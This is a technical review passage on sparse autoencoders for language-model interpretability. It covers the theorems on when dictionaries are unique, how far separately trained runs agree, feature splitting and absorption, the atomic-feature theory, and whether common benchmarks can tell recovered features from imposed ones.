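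In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer proved that some data can be explained by only one dictionary, apart from order and scale. If the true dictionary has *k* directions and any 2*m* of them are linearly independent, suitably chosen codes with *m* active directions produce such data. Their theorem uses *m* · C(*k*, *m*)² samples, where C(*k*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* directions from *k*. That is 9 samples for three directions with one active, but a 195-digit number of samples for 4,096 directions with 40 active.

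That many samples are enough but may not be necessary. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, studied dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions and found that far fewer samples suffice, on the order of *k*³/(*k* − *m*)². For 768 directions with 40 active, the formula gives about 850, up to a constant factor. However, the samples must be well spread, and the result doesn't cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, which most researchers want. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), which has the same restriction, shows that enough random sparse samples determine a square, invertible dictionary.

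Real activations also contain noise, or at least parts that no sparse code captures. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), Garfinkle and Hillar gave conditions under which small errors in the data cause only small errors in the dictionary. They also showed that if a researcher overestimates the number of directions, she is guaranteed to recover more of the true ones the closer her estimate is to the true number. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and compare dictionaries that differ both in size and in the number of active directions.

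### What recent theory proves about sparse autoencoders

*Position* (Song et al., 2025) applies the two classical requirements, varied codes and a well-behaved dictionary, to sparse autoencoders. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of one of its results, a TopK autoencoder's dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the autoencoder keeps exactly the permitted number of latents and makes no reconstruction error. The reason is that if the encoder recovers every permitted code after it is decoded, no two of those codes can produce the same activation. But zero error on the training data doesn't guarantee that the encoder recovers every permitted code, and autoencoders for real language models don't achieve even zero error on that data.

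Other theorems concern the best solution to the training objective. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders don't in general recover the true features completely. They do in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input has only one active feature, because there is then no mixture to shrink or misread. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions form an acute angle. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most 2*n* such directions, so with 768 dimensions the theorem covers at most 1,536 features. The superposition hypothesis is interesting mainly because a network might store far more features than that.

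Even if there is only one best solution, training may not find it. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100,000 artificial samples built from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. Random directions almost certainly have a spark of 81, far above the required 10. Yet a standard autoencoder learned directions whose average cosine similarity with the true ones was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

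Their own design trains the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from the first latent alone, then from the first two, and so on, which gives the latents a fixed order. This design reached 0.81. They also prove that its best solution recovers the true dictionary exactly, including the order, if the spark condition holds and the features differ in how often they occur. The theorem also needs varied data, though it doesn't state this condition, because no method could recover two directions that are always active together in the same proportion.

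Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm recovers all the features when the data follow their statistical model. In that model, each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. For example, a language model that has to predict the word "burglary" might combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window". The algorithm adjusts each latent's threshold during training so that the latent is active about as often as intended. They also ran a practical version on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but they had no list of true features to compare the results with.

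Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries do not uniquely determine the codes. For any encoder that uses such a dictionary, another encoder rebuilds the activations equally well but switches on different latents. With the three directions above, for example, one encoder could describe (1, 1) with the two axes and another could use the diagonal. So even if two training runs produce the same dictionary, their encoders may identify different features in the same input.

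Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. The reconstruction error must be small, and the directions active on any two inputs must all be nearly perpendicular to one another. Features must also appear in enough different combinations and at enough different strengths. Among other things, every feature must have pairs of inputs that share only that feature, which is how the two planes determined **a**. As the reconstruction error goes to zero, so do the differences between any two solutions. Unlike the older conditions, these apply only to combinations of latents that actually occur, so researchers can measure how closely a trained autoencoder meets them.

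They tested this on noiseless data made from 4,096 random directions. With a standard TopK autoencoder, directions from separate runs had an average similarity of only 0.61, and of the latents active in either run, only 11% were active in both. This design was at a disadvantage because the strengths in the artificial data could be negative and TopK allowed only positive ones. Allowing negative strengths raised the similarity to 0.94, but the overlap in active latents was still only 49%. A slower method for finding codes reached 91% overlap with the same dictionaries, so the directions were nearly right, but the simple encoder couldn't find the codes that went with them. With a more powerful encoder and a penalty that keeps directions apart, both the similarity and the overlap exceeded 99%.

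The improvement did not carry over to the language model Pythia-160M. The most powerful design had the lowest reconstruction error there, but its runs matched each other slightly less closely than the standard design's did. The similarity of the directions was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the standard design, and the overlap between active latents was 38%, compared with 40%. Nelson and colleagues think the main obstacle is training. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse sums of directions.

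Real activations could break each of the main conditions in these theorems:

| Condition | How real activations may break it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary rebuilds activations almost exactly | The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained |
| Very few features are active at once | An average token activated up to about 300 latents in Claude |
| Directions that are active together are well separated | Related features may have similar directions, and trained dictionaries often contain near-opposites |
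| Features occur in varied combinations | Some features may appear only with certain others, as "digit in base64" does with "base64" |
| Each feature contributes along one straight line | Days of the week lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions |

The first two rows describe trained dictionaries, so those results could be due to poor training. If Claude's activations have an exact sparse description, nobody has found it.

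### What the objective does when its assumptions fail

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what any dictionary must look like if no small change would lower the training loss. He doesn't assume that the data came from a true dictionary. One consequence is that no latent in such a dictionary switches on only when another is already on.

This explains something Bricken and colleagues noticed. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had separate latents for letters in base64, digits in base64, and so on. The network could still have a general feature for base64. Suppose it represents base64 text along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the text is a digit, so that digits give (1, 1) and other base64 text gives (1, 0). With a dictionary of these two directions, the total strength for a digit is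 2. Replacing (0, 1) with the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) lowers the total to about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation, so the penalty favours the one with the diagonal, in which the base64 latent stays off for digits.

More varied data would prevent this. If the network also used (0, 1) for digits outside base64, that activation would sometimes appear alone, and the second dictionary could rebuild it only with a negative strength. Without such data, the optimal dictionary describes the network incorrectly, even though the activations are linear and sparse.

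Dorrell also studied the extreme case that Sharkey and colleagues warned about, in which a dictionary is large enough to have a latent for nearly every data point. Each activation direction then gets its own latent, so (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), which point the same way, would share one.

He found that trained autoencoders satisfy his conditions on the data used to train them, but increasingly fail them as the data become less similar. A dictionary can therefore be optimal for one collection of text and not for another, even for the same network.

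### Unique, but relative to a form

The theorems rule out every rival dictionary without examining each one, which Körner thought impossible, much as Baird's key rules out every other key. They can do this because they define a rival exactly, as a set of directions whose weighted sums rebuild the activations with no more than a certain number active at once. Malpas asked Schaper where her criterion for a scheme came from. Here the researcher chooses the criterion, and someone who chooses a different one can prove that a different answer is unique.

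Suppose half of a network's activations lie along (1, 0) and the other half along (0.6, 0.8), with strengths of 1 and −1 equally common. If we assume that the dictionary contains two directions and that only one is active at a time, these two directions are the only solution. Principal component analysis assumes that the directions are perpendicular and chooses the first to capture the most variance. It also has only one solution, apart from sign. The first direction is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two lines, and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second is (−0.45, 0.89) and accounts for the rest. The two methods have no direction in common, although both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

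In this case we have a reason to prefer the sparse description, because the activations lie on two lines and the perpendicular directions don't explain why. So a researcher can have evidence for the form of a dictionary, but it has to come from the activations or from what the network does with them, because a theorem that assumes sparsity can't also be evidence for it.

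## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights that are unrelated to the network it describes. If the network has its own features and the method finds them, two autoencoders that start from different random weights should learn the same dictionary. In practice, the dictionaries only partly overlap. Some researchers take this as a sign that no dictionary is the correct one. Others think training reliably finds the most common features but has too few latents left to cover the rest.

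### Two runs from different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The largest pair, with about 131,000 latents each for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. A pair with 32,768 latents each for a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%.

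Latents have no fixed order, so the same latent could be number 5 in one dictionary and number 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this twice, once for the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once for the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a pair this close would hardly ever occur by chance.

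When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, apparently towards a level above zero.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so being interpretable does not guarantee that a latent will appear in another run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted which texts activated the latent with a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect. The partner assigned to it from the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to letters inside longer words, often foreign ones.

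Separately trained dictionaries agreed less when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local minima where training can settle. They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses. Their explanation doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a loss can have a single best solution even if training usually misses it.

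Song and colleagues reported much better agreement in *Position*. They measured the average similarity of matched decoder directions and got about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since a pair can raise this average and still fail Paulo and Belrose's test. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size, chose a different layer, and reported each type of autoencoder at the settings where its runs agreed best. Their matched latents tended to mean the same thing. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of two matched latents were on a scale from 1 to 10. The pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3, and those with the least similar averaged 1.7.

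### Latents that return and latents that don't

With enough training runs, researchers can estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it, regardless of encoder weights. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

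The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention one suggested explanation, that the studies differed in how many latents were dead (never switched on). The more consistent designs in the table also reconstruct the activations less well, but that can't fully explain their consistency. A ReLU autoencoder with 91 active latents and a TopK autoencoder with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, but 76% of the ReLU autoencoder's latents were stable,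 compared with 62% of the TopK autoencoder's.

The unstable latents matter less for what GPT-2 predicts. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction, put the result back into the network and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. This still made predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable latents made them much worse. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% against 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% against 32%).

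Even unstable latents can capture structure that recurs across runs. Suppose a network stores several features as directions in one plane. One run may describe the plane with one set of directions and another run with a rotated set, so the plane recurs even though the individual directions don't. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data like this, with 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. GPT-2's unstable latents behaved similarly. Axes fitted to the unstable latents of one run described those of another run nearly as well.

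The result for GPT-2 is less informative than the artificial one because the shared subspace is so large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents effectively filled 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace covering more than half of the dimensions does little to narrow down where the features are, unlike a plane in a 32-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues also warn that rotation within a subspace may not account for every unstable latent.

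### Similar directions can have different effects

Two latents can point in the same direction but activate on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents from different seeds have the same effect on the model's output, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed what one latent adds at a given layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

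Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

Li also derived a cheaper check that uses only what the two latents add at the layer itself. The squared difference between their contributions, as a fraction of the first latent's squared contribution, is

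1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* is the similarity of their strengths across image patches, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li set the limit at 0.25. If two latents have identical directions and equal overall strength (*c* = *r* = 1) but *ρ* is 0.8, the result is 0.4, so they fail. If their strengths agree perfectly but *c* is 0.7, it is 0.6. Latents that barely count as shared under the usual threshold are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The check predicted the outcome of the full test for all but about 1% of pairs.

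This fits the earlier result for Pythia-160M, where the directions in separate runs had an average similarity of 0.81 but only 40% of the active latents overlapped. The share of features that match by direction alone probably overstates how similarly two dictionaries describe what a network is doing.

### Splitting, absorption and combination

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also studied two dictionaries for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

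They tested completeness by stitching, or moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, they call it novel, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts instead of joining them. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the GPT-2 latents by whether their similarity to the closest direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

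By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, up from 2.70 on other text, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, which is unsurprising for one with 768 latents.

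The latents that were not novel are a bigger problem for the idea of canonical units, because a larger dictionary replaces or changes some of the old latents as well as adding new ones. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one, as when latents for letters and digits in base64 replaced the base64 latent. In feature absorption, the broad latent survives but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" when the dictionary also has a latent for that word. Anyone who used the first latent to find words starting with L would miss "lion" without knowing it. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption, since one active latent that includes both directions is penalized less than two.

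Larger dictionaries can also combine properties into single latents. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If every blue square has the same strengths along "blue" and "square", both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is again lower with nine latents, even though the network uses six directions. Adding three sizes would give 9 properties and 27 combinations.

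To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. It broke the "Einstein" latent down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The parts of the "rugby" latent included sports, words that begin with R and references to Ireland. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents that smaller autoencoders had learned directly from GPT-2's activations.

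This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share parts, but not that the network builds "Einstein" out of those parts. The meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. It also assumes that the directions are sparse sums, as the first autoencoder does for activations. A network could have a separate direction for Einstein and still place it close to those for physics and Germany.

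Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues think that such units may exist and that the variation between dictionaries is what we should expect if they do. They begin with a postulate. For every input *x*, the vector *f*(*x*) that a model produces is

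*f*(*x*) = *A* *z*(*x*)

where the columns of *A* are *M* fixed directions and *z*(*x*) lists their strengths, none of them negative and at most *K* of them above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough for two different codes to give clearly different vectors. Formally, ‖*A**v*‖ ≥ *γ*‖*v*‖ for every list of numbers *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries, where *γ* is a fixed positive number. Peng and colleagues call the directions and their strengths atomic features, or atoms.

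Their first theorem concerns a rival dictionary that also reproduces *f* exactly, using *m* directions with at most *k* active. It assumes that the atoms occur in every combination of *K*, with sufficiently varied strengths. The rival must then be the atomic dictionary itself, apart from the order of the directions, if any of these holds:

- it uses fewer active directions (*k* < *K*)
- it has the same size and the same limit on active directions (*m* = *M* and *k* = *K*)
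- it is smaller and uses fewer than twice as many active directions (*m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*)

So nobody can shorten the descriptions, and shortening the dictionary at least doubles the length of some of them. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word until they need to describe a tree on its own.

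The coloured-shapes example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, even though its nine latents need one active direction where the atoms need two. Every blue square in the example has the same strengths of "blue" and "square", and nothing is both red and blue. If those strengths varied separately, the activations for blue squares would spread over part of a plane, and no single direction could rebuild them all. Whether the sparsity penalty leads to combinations or to atoms therefore depends on how varied the network's activations are.

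A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* latents, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, recovers atom *i* whenever

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most common. This theorem no longer requires every combination of atoms to occur, but each atom must sometimes appear without any given other one. A further theorem covers hierarchies, where a parent such as "music" is active whenever its child "jazz" is. For both theorems the researchers have to choose the number of active latents correctly.

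The guarantee is weak. If the *i*-th most common atom occurred with frequency proportional to 1/*i*², a dictionary four times as large would be guaranteed to recover only twice as many atoms. The theory also gives no value for *C*, so it predicts that dictionaries will share many directions, but not how many. Peng and colleagues tested three consequences of the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

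| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for common atoms persist as dictionaries grow | Match the directions of a 4,096-latent dictionary with those of five larger ones | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in all five |
| Dictionaries trained on different text share common atoms | Compare dictionaries from five collections of text, each with 16,384 latents | 26–59% of directions matched; for principal components, at most 15% |
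| Large dictionaries contain both parents and children | Look for single latents that detect 834 categories of word prefixes, places and organisms | Average detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

Two 4,096-latent dictionaries for Gemini that differed only in their seeds shared 87% of their directions, which is impressive. But at 32,768 latents, dictionaries with different seeds shared only 54%, and 48% of directions persisted in both of the larger dictionaries. The theory that there are atoms can explain this drop, because the extra latents stand for rarer atoms, and Peng and colleagues found that rarer latents were less likely to persist. However, someone who thinks there are no atoms could also expect common patterns in the data to be easier to learn.

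The third result also needs care because a larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so its best detector for a category would tend to improve anyway. Stronger evidence is that some broad latents disappeared and then returned. The table below shows what share of words with each two-letter beginning activate the latent that best detects words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries.

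| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing latents in small dictionaries to molecules, which mix several atoms. Suppose "pet" is a parent with the children "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one latent, the best choice is a mixture that is active for every pet. With room for two, it is best to mix "pet" with "dog" in one and "pet" with "cat" in the other, so no latent covers all pets. With room for three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. On this account, splitting and absorption happen at intermediate sizes and go away in larger dictionaries. However, Peng and colleagues used the directions of the 131,072-latent dictionary as the atoms when they broke down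 latents from small dictionaries, so this analysis can't show that those directions have no parts of their own.

The number of active latents also matters. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest. When they allowed 128 in the small ones too, the dip for words starting with "a" disappeared, which suggests that the splitting came mainly from allowing too few active latents. The same change lowered the share of persistent directions at 4,096 latents to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

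This may partly reconcile Peng and colleagues with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. If GPT-2's activations combine more features than that, large dictionaries should be full of mixtures such as "Einstein" under the atomic theory. But the two studies also used different kinds of model. Peng and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. They have not yet tested their predictions on the residual stream of a text-generating model, where Leask and colleagues found their combinations.

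### When agreement is evidence

Song and colleagues argue in *Position* that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. If latents change with the seed, others can't replicate findings about them, and researchers must label them again after every run. Researchers who steer a model with a latent, or try to remove knowledge by deleting one, also assume that the latent is well defined. Some people object that a dictionary only has to be useful, or that circuits matter more than single features. Song and colleagues reply that a useful dictionary is more valuable if its parts are stable, and that a circuit made of unstable latents is hard to check.

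In artificial data, runs that agree more with each other tend to learn dictionaries closer to the true one. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on sums of known directions, varying the number of directions and how unequal their frequencies were. Similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with similarity to the true dictionary. Choi and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best code for each input. This recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, and on real models the directions agreed between runs 18% better than the average for six existing methods.

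Separate training runs can disagree even when each has found the true directions. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 true directions. The latents that best matched the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but separate runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because each run used its spare latents differently.

Runs can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Principal component analysis has no random start, so two runs on the same activations give the same directions. They would agree even in the earlier example where the first component lay halfway between the two directions that generated the data.

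Archetypal autoencoders, which build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points, had appeared unusually consistent, but Brzozowski and Chung found that every run had started from the same dictionary. When they gave the runs different starts, the learned dictionaries were about twice as far apart as those from ordinary TopK runs. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, an earlier public collection from Google, had started from the same seed. They think this probably affected a study that had matched latents across Gemma Scope's layers.

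Training choices can raise agreement by making a dictionary smaller. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the size of an autoencoder's weights. The share of working latents that separate runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents working in one case. Given those figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the rise in their share. Steering with the surviving latents worked in 13% of attempts, up from 6% without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have learned much the same latents.

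Changing the data or the network is a harder test than changing the seed. Principal components agree perfectly across seeds but mostly failed when Peng and colleagues compared them across collections of text. They also compared their two embedding models and found about 11,000 pairs of latents, or 8% of each dictionary, that responded similarly to texts. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group of latents collapsed, so the method does not produce stable latents from just any activations.

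Körner had in mind a comparison between rival schemes, but all these dictionaries share the same form. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six directions, always at the same strengths, and researchers train autoencoders with nine latents, one active at a time. Every successful run will find the same nine colour-shape combinations, so the dictionaries will match perfectly even though the network doesn't use those combinations as units. The researchers would get a different dictionary if they used six latents with two active at a time, but not if they only changed the random seed.

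## Do the usual tests tell recovered features from imposed ones?

The usual tests don't reliably tell recovered features from imposed ones. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations, how easily its latents can be described, whether a few latents can detect a known concept, and whether editing latents changes the network's output as intended. Dictionaries with random or nearly random directions sometimes score almost as well as fully trained ones. Interventions give better evidence that a network uses a direction, but even successful ones can mislead.

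### What each test could prove

| Test | What researchers do | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Compare the activations with the rebuilt versions | The dictionary keeps most of the information in the activations |
| Readable descriptions | Have a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then have a model use the description to predict which other texts will | The latent responds to something we can put into words |
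| Probing with few latents | Pick the latents that differ most between texts with and without a known concept, and train a simple classifier on them | The activations carry the concept, and a few latents pick it out |
| Causal editing | Change some latents, put the result back into the network, and check its output | The output depends on what the edit changed |

A latent could pass any of the first three tests even if the network did nothing with its direction. Editing addresses the question more directly because it changes the activations that the rest of the network uses. In RAVEL, a common version of this test, researchers start from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes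 and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

High scores are evidence of recovery only if a dictionary with the wrong directions would score lower. To check this, researchers need either data with known features or deliberately weakened dictionaries for comparison.

### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, so that the settings matched the data. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

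When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The data contained enough information to find the features, since TopK found them.

In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not show that TopK's dictionary contained several times as many true features as the others.

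These percentages make the dictionaries look somewhat worse than they are, because they count rare and common features equally. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The autoencoders recovered mainly the common features, as the theory of Peng and colleagues would predict. But a dictionary with the right directions for about half of all feature occurrences still describes the other half wrongly, and someone without the list of true features couldn't tell which latents to trust.

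In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked some of the other tests by training 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 features, many of them in hierarchies. Probing did fairly well, and on some tasks its ranking of the resulting dictionaries correlated at more than 0.8 with their similarity to the true features. But an easy probing task can hide large differences between dictionaries. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features exceeded 99% for almost every dictionary, while the dictionaries' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

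Two tests that delete latents did much worse. One starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as being a doctor and being male, and measures whether deleting the latents for one removes the confusion. At its usual setting, this test ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other test deletes the latents for one profession and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work. At its usual setting, its scores did not correlate with how similar the dictionaries were to the true features. On the real model Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests fell during training when Chanin deleted 500 latents, as though training made the dictionaries worse.

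Even the better tests often fail to tell similar designs apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

The activations in all this artificial data were constructed as sparse sums of directions. Any failure on this data therefore occurred under the conditions that suit autoencoders best, but a test that passes could still fail on a network whose features have some other form.

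### Dictionaries with random directions

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps the random direction it starts with. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, still learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** A direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above, which is within about 37 degrees.
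- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random. Only the thresholds and the directions learn.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
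| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On readable descriptions, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.90. Some of the soft-frozen dictionary's latents had quite abstract descriptions, such as words that express kindness. The paper's main comparisons use whichever handicapped dictionary did best on each test. Besides the result for descriptions, the best scores were 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained dictionary, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. None of the three handicapped dictionaries matched the trained one on every test. The frozen decoder came close on probing but scored 0.55 on editing, not far above the score for making no edit.

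Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per dictionary, so the remaining results don't establish that the dictionaries were equally good. Some of the ties are also uninformative. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored only 0.51 on editing and the frozen decoder 0.49, which suggests neither was much use there.

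A defender of autoencoders can also say that soft-frozen directions learn a lot. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a true feature is almost perpendicular to a latent's starting direction. The latent can keep a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and point the rest towards the feature. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times the chance level. The encoder can also learn exactly when the feature is present. Readable soft-frozen latents therefore don't show that random directions are readable.

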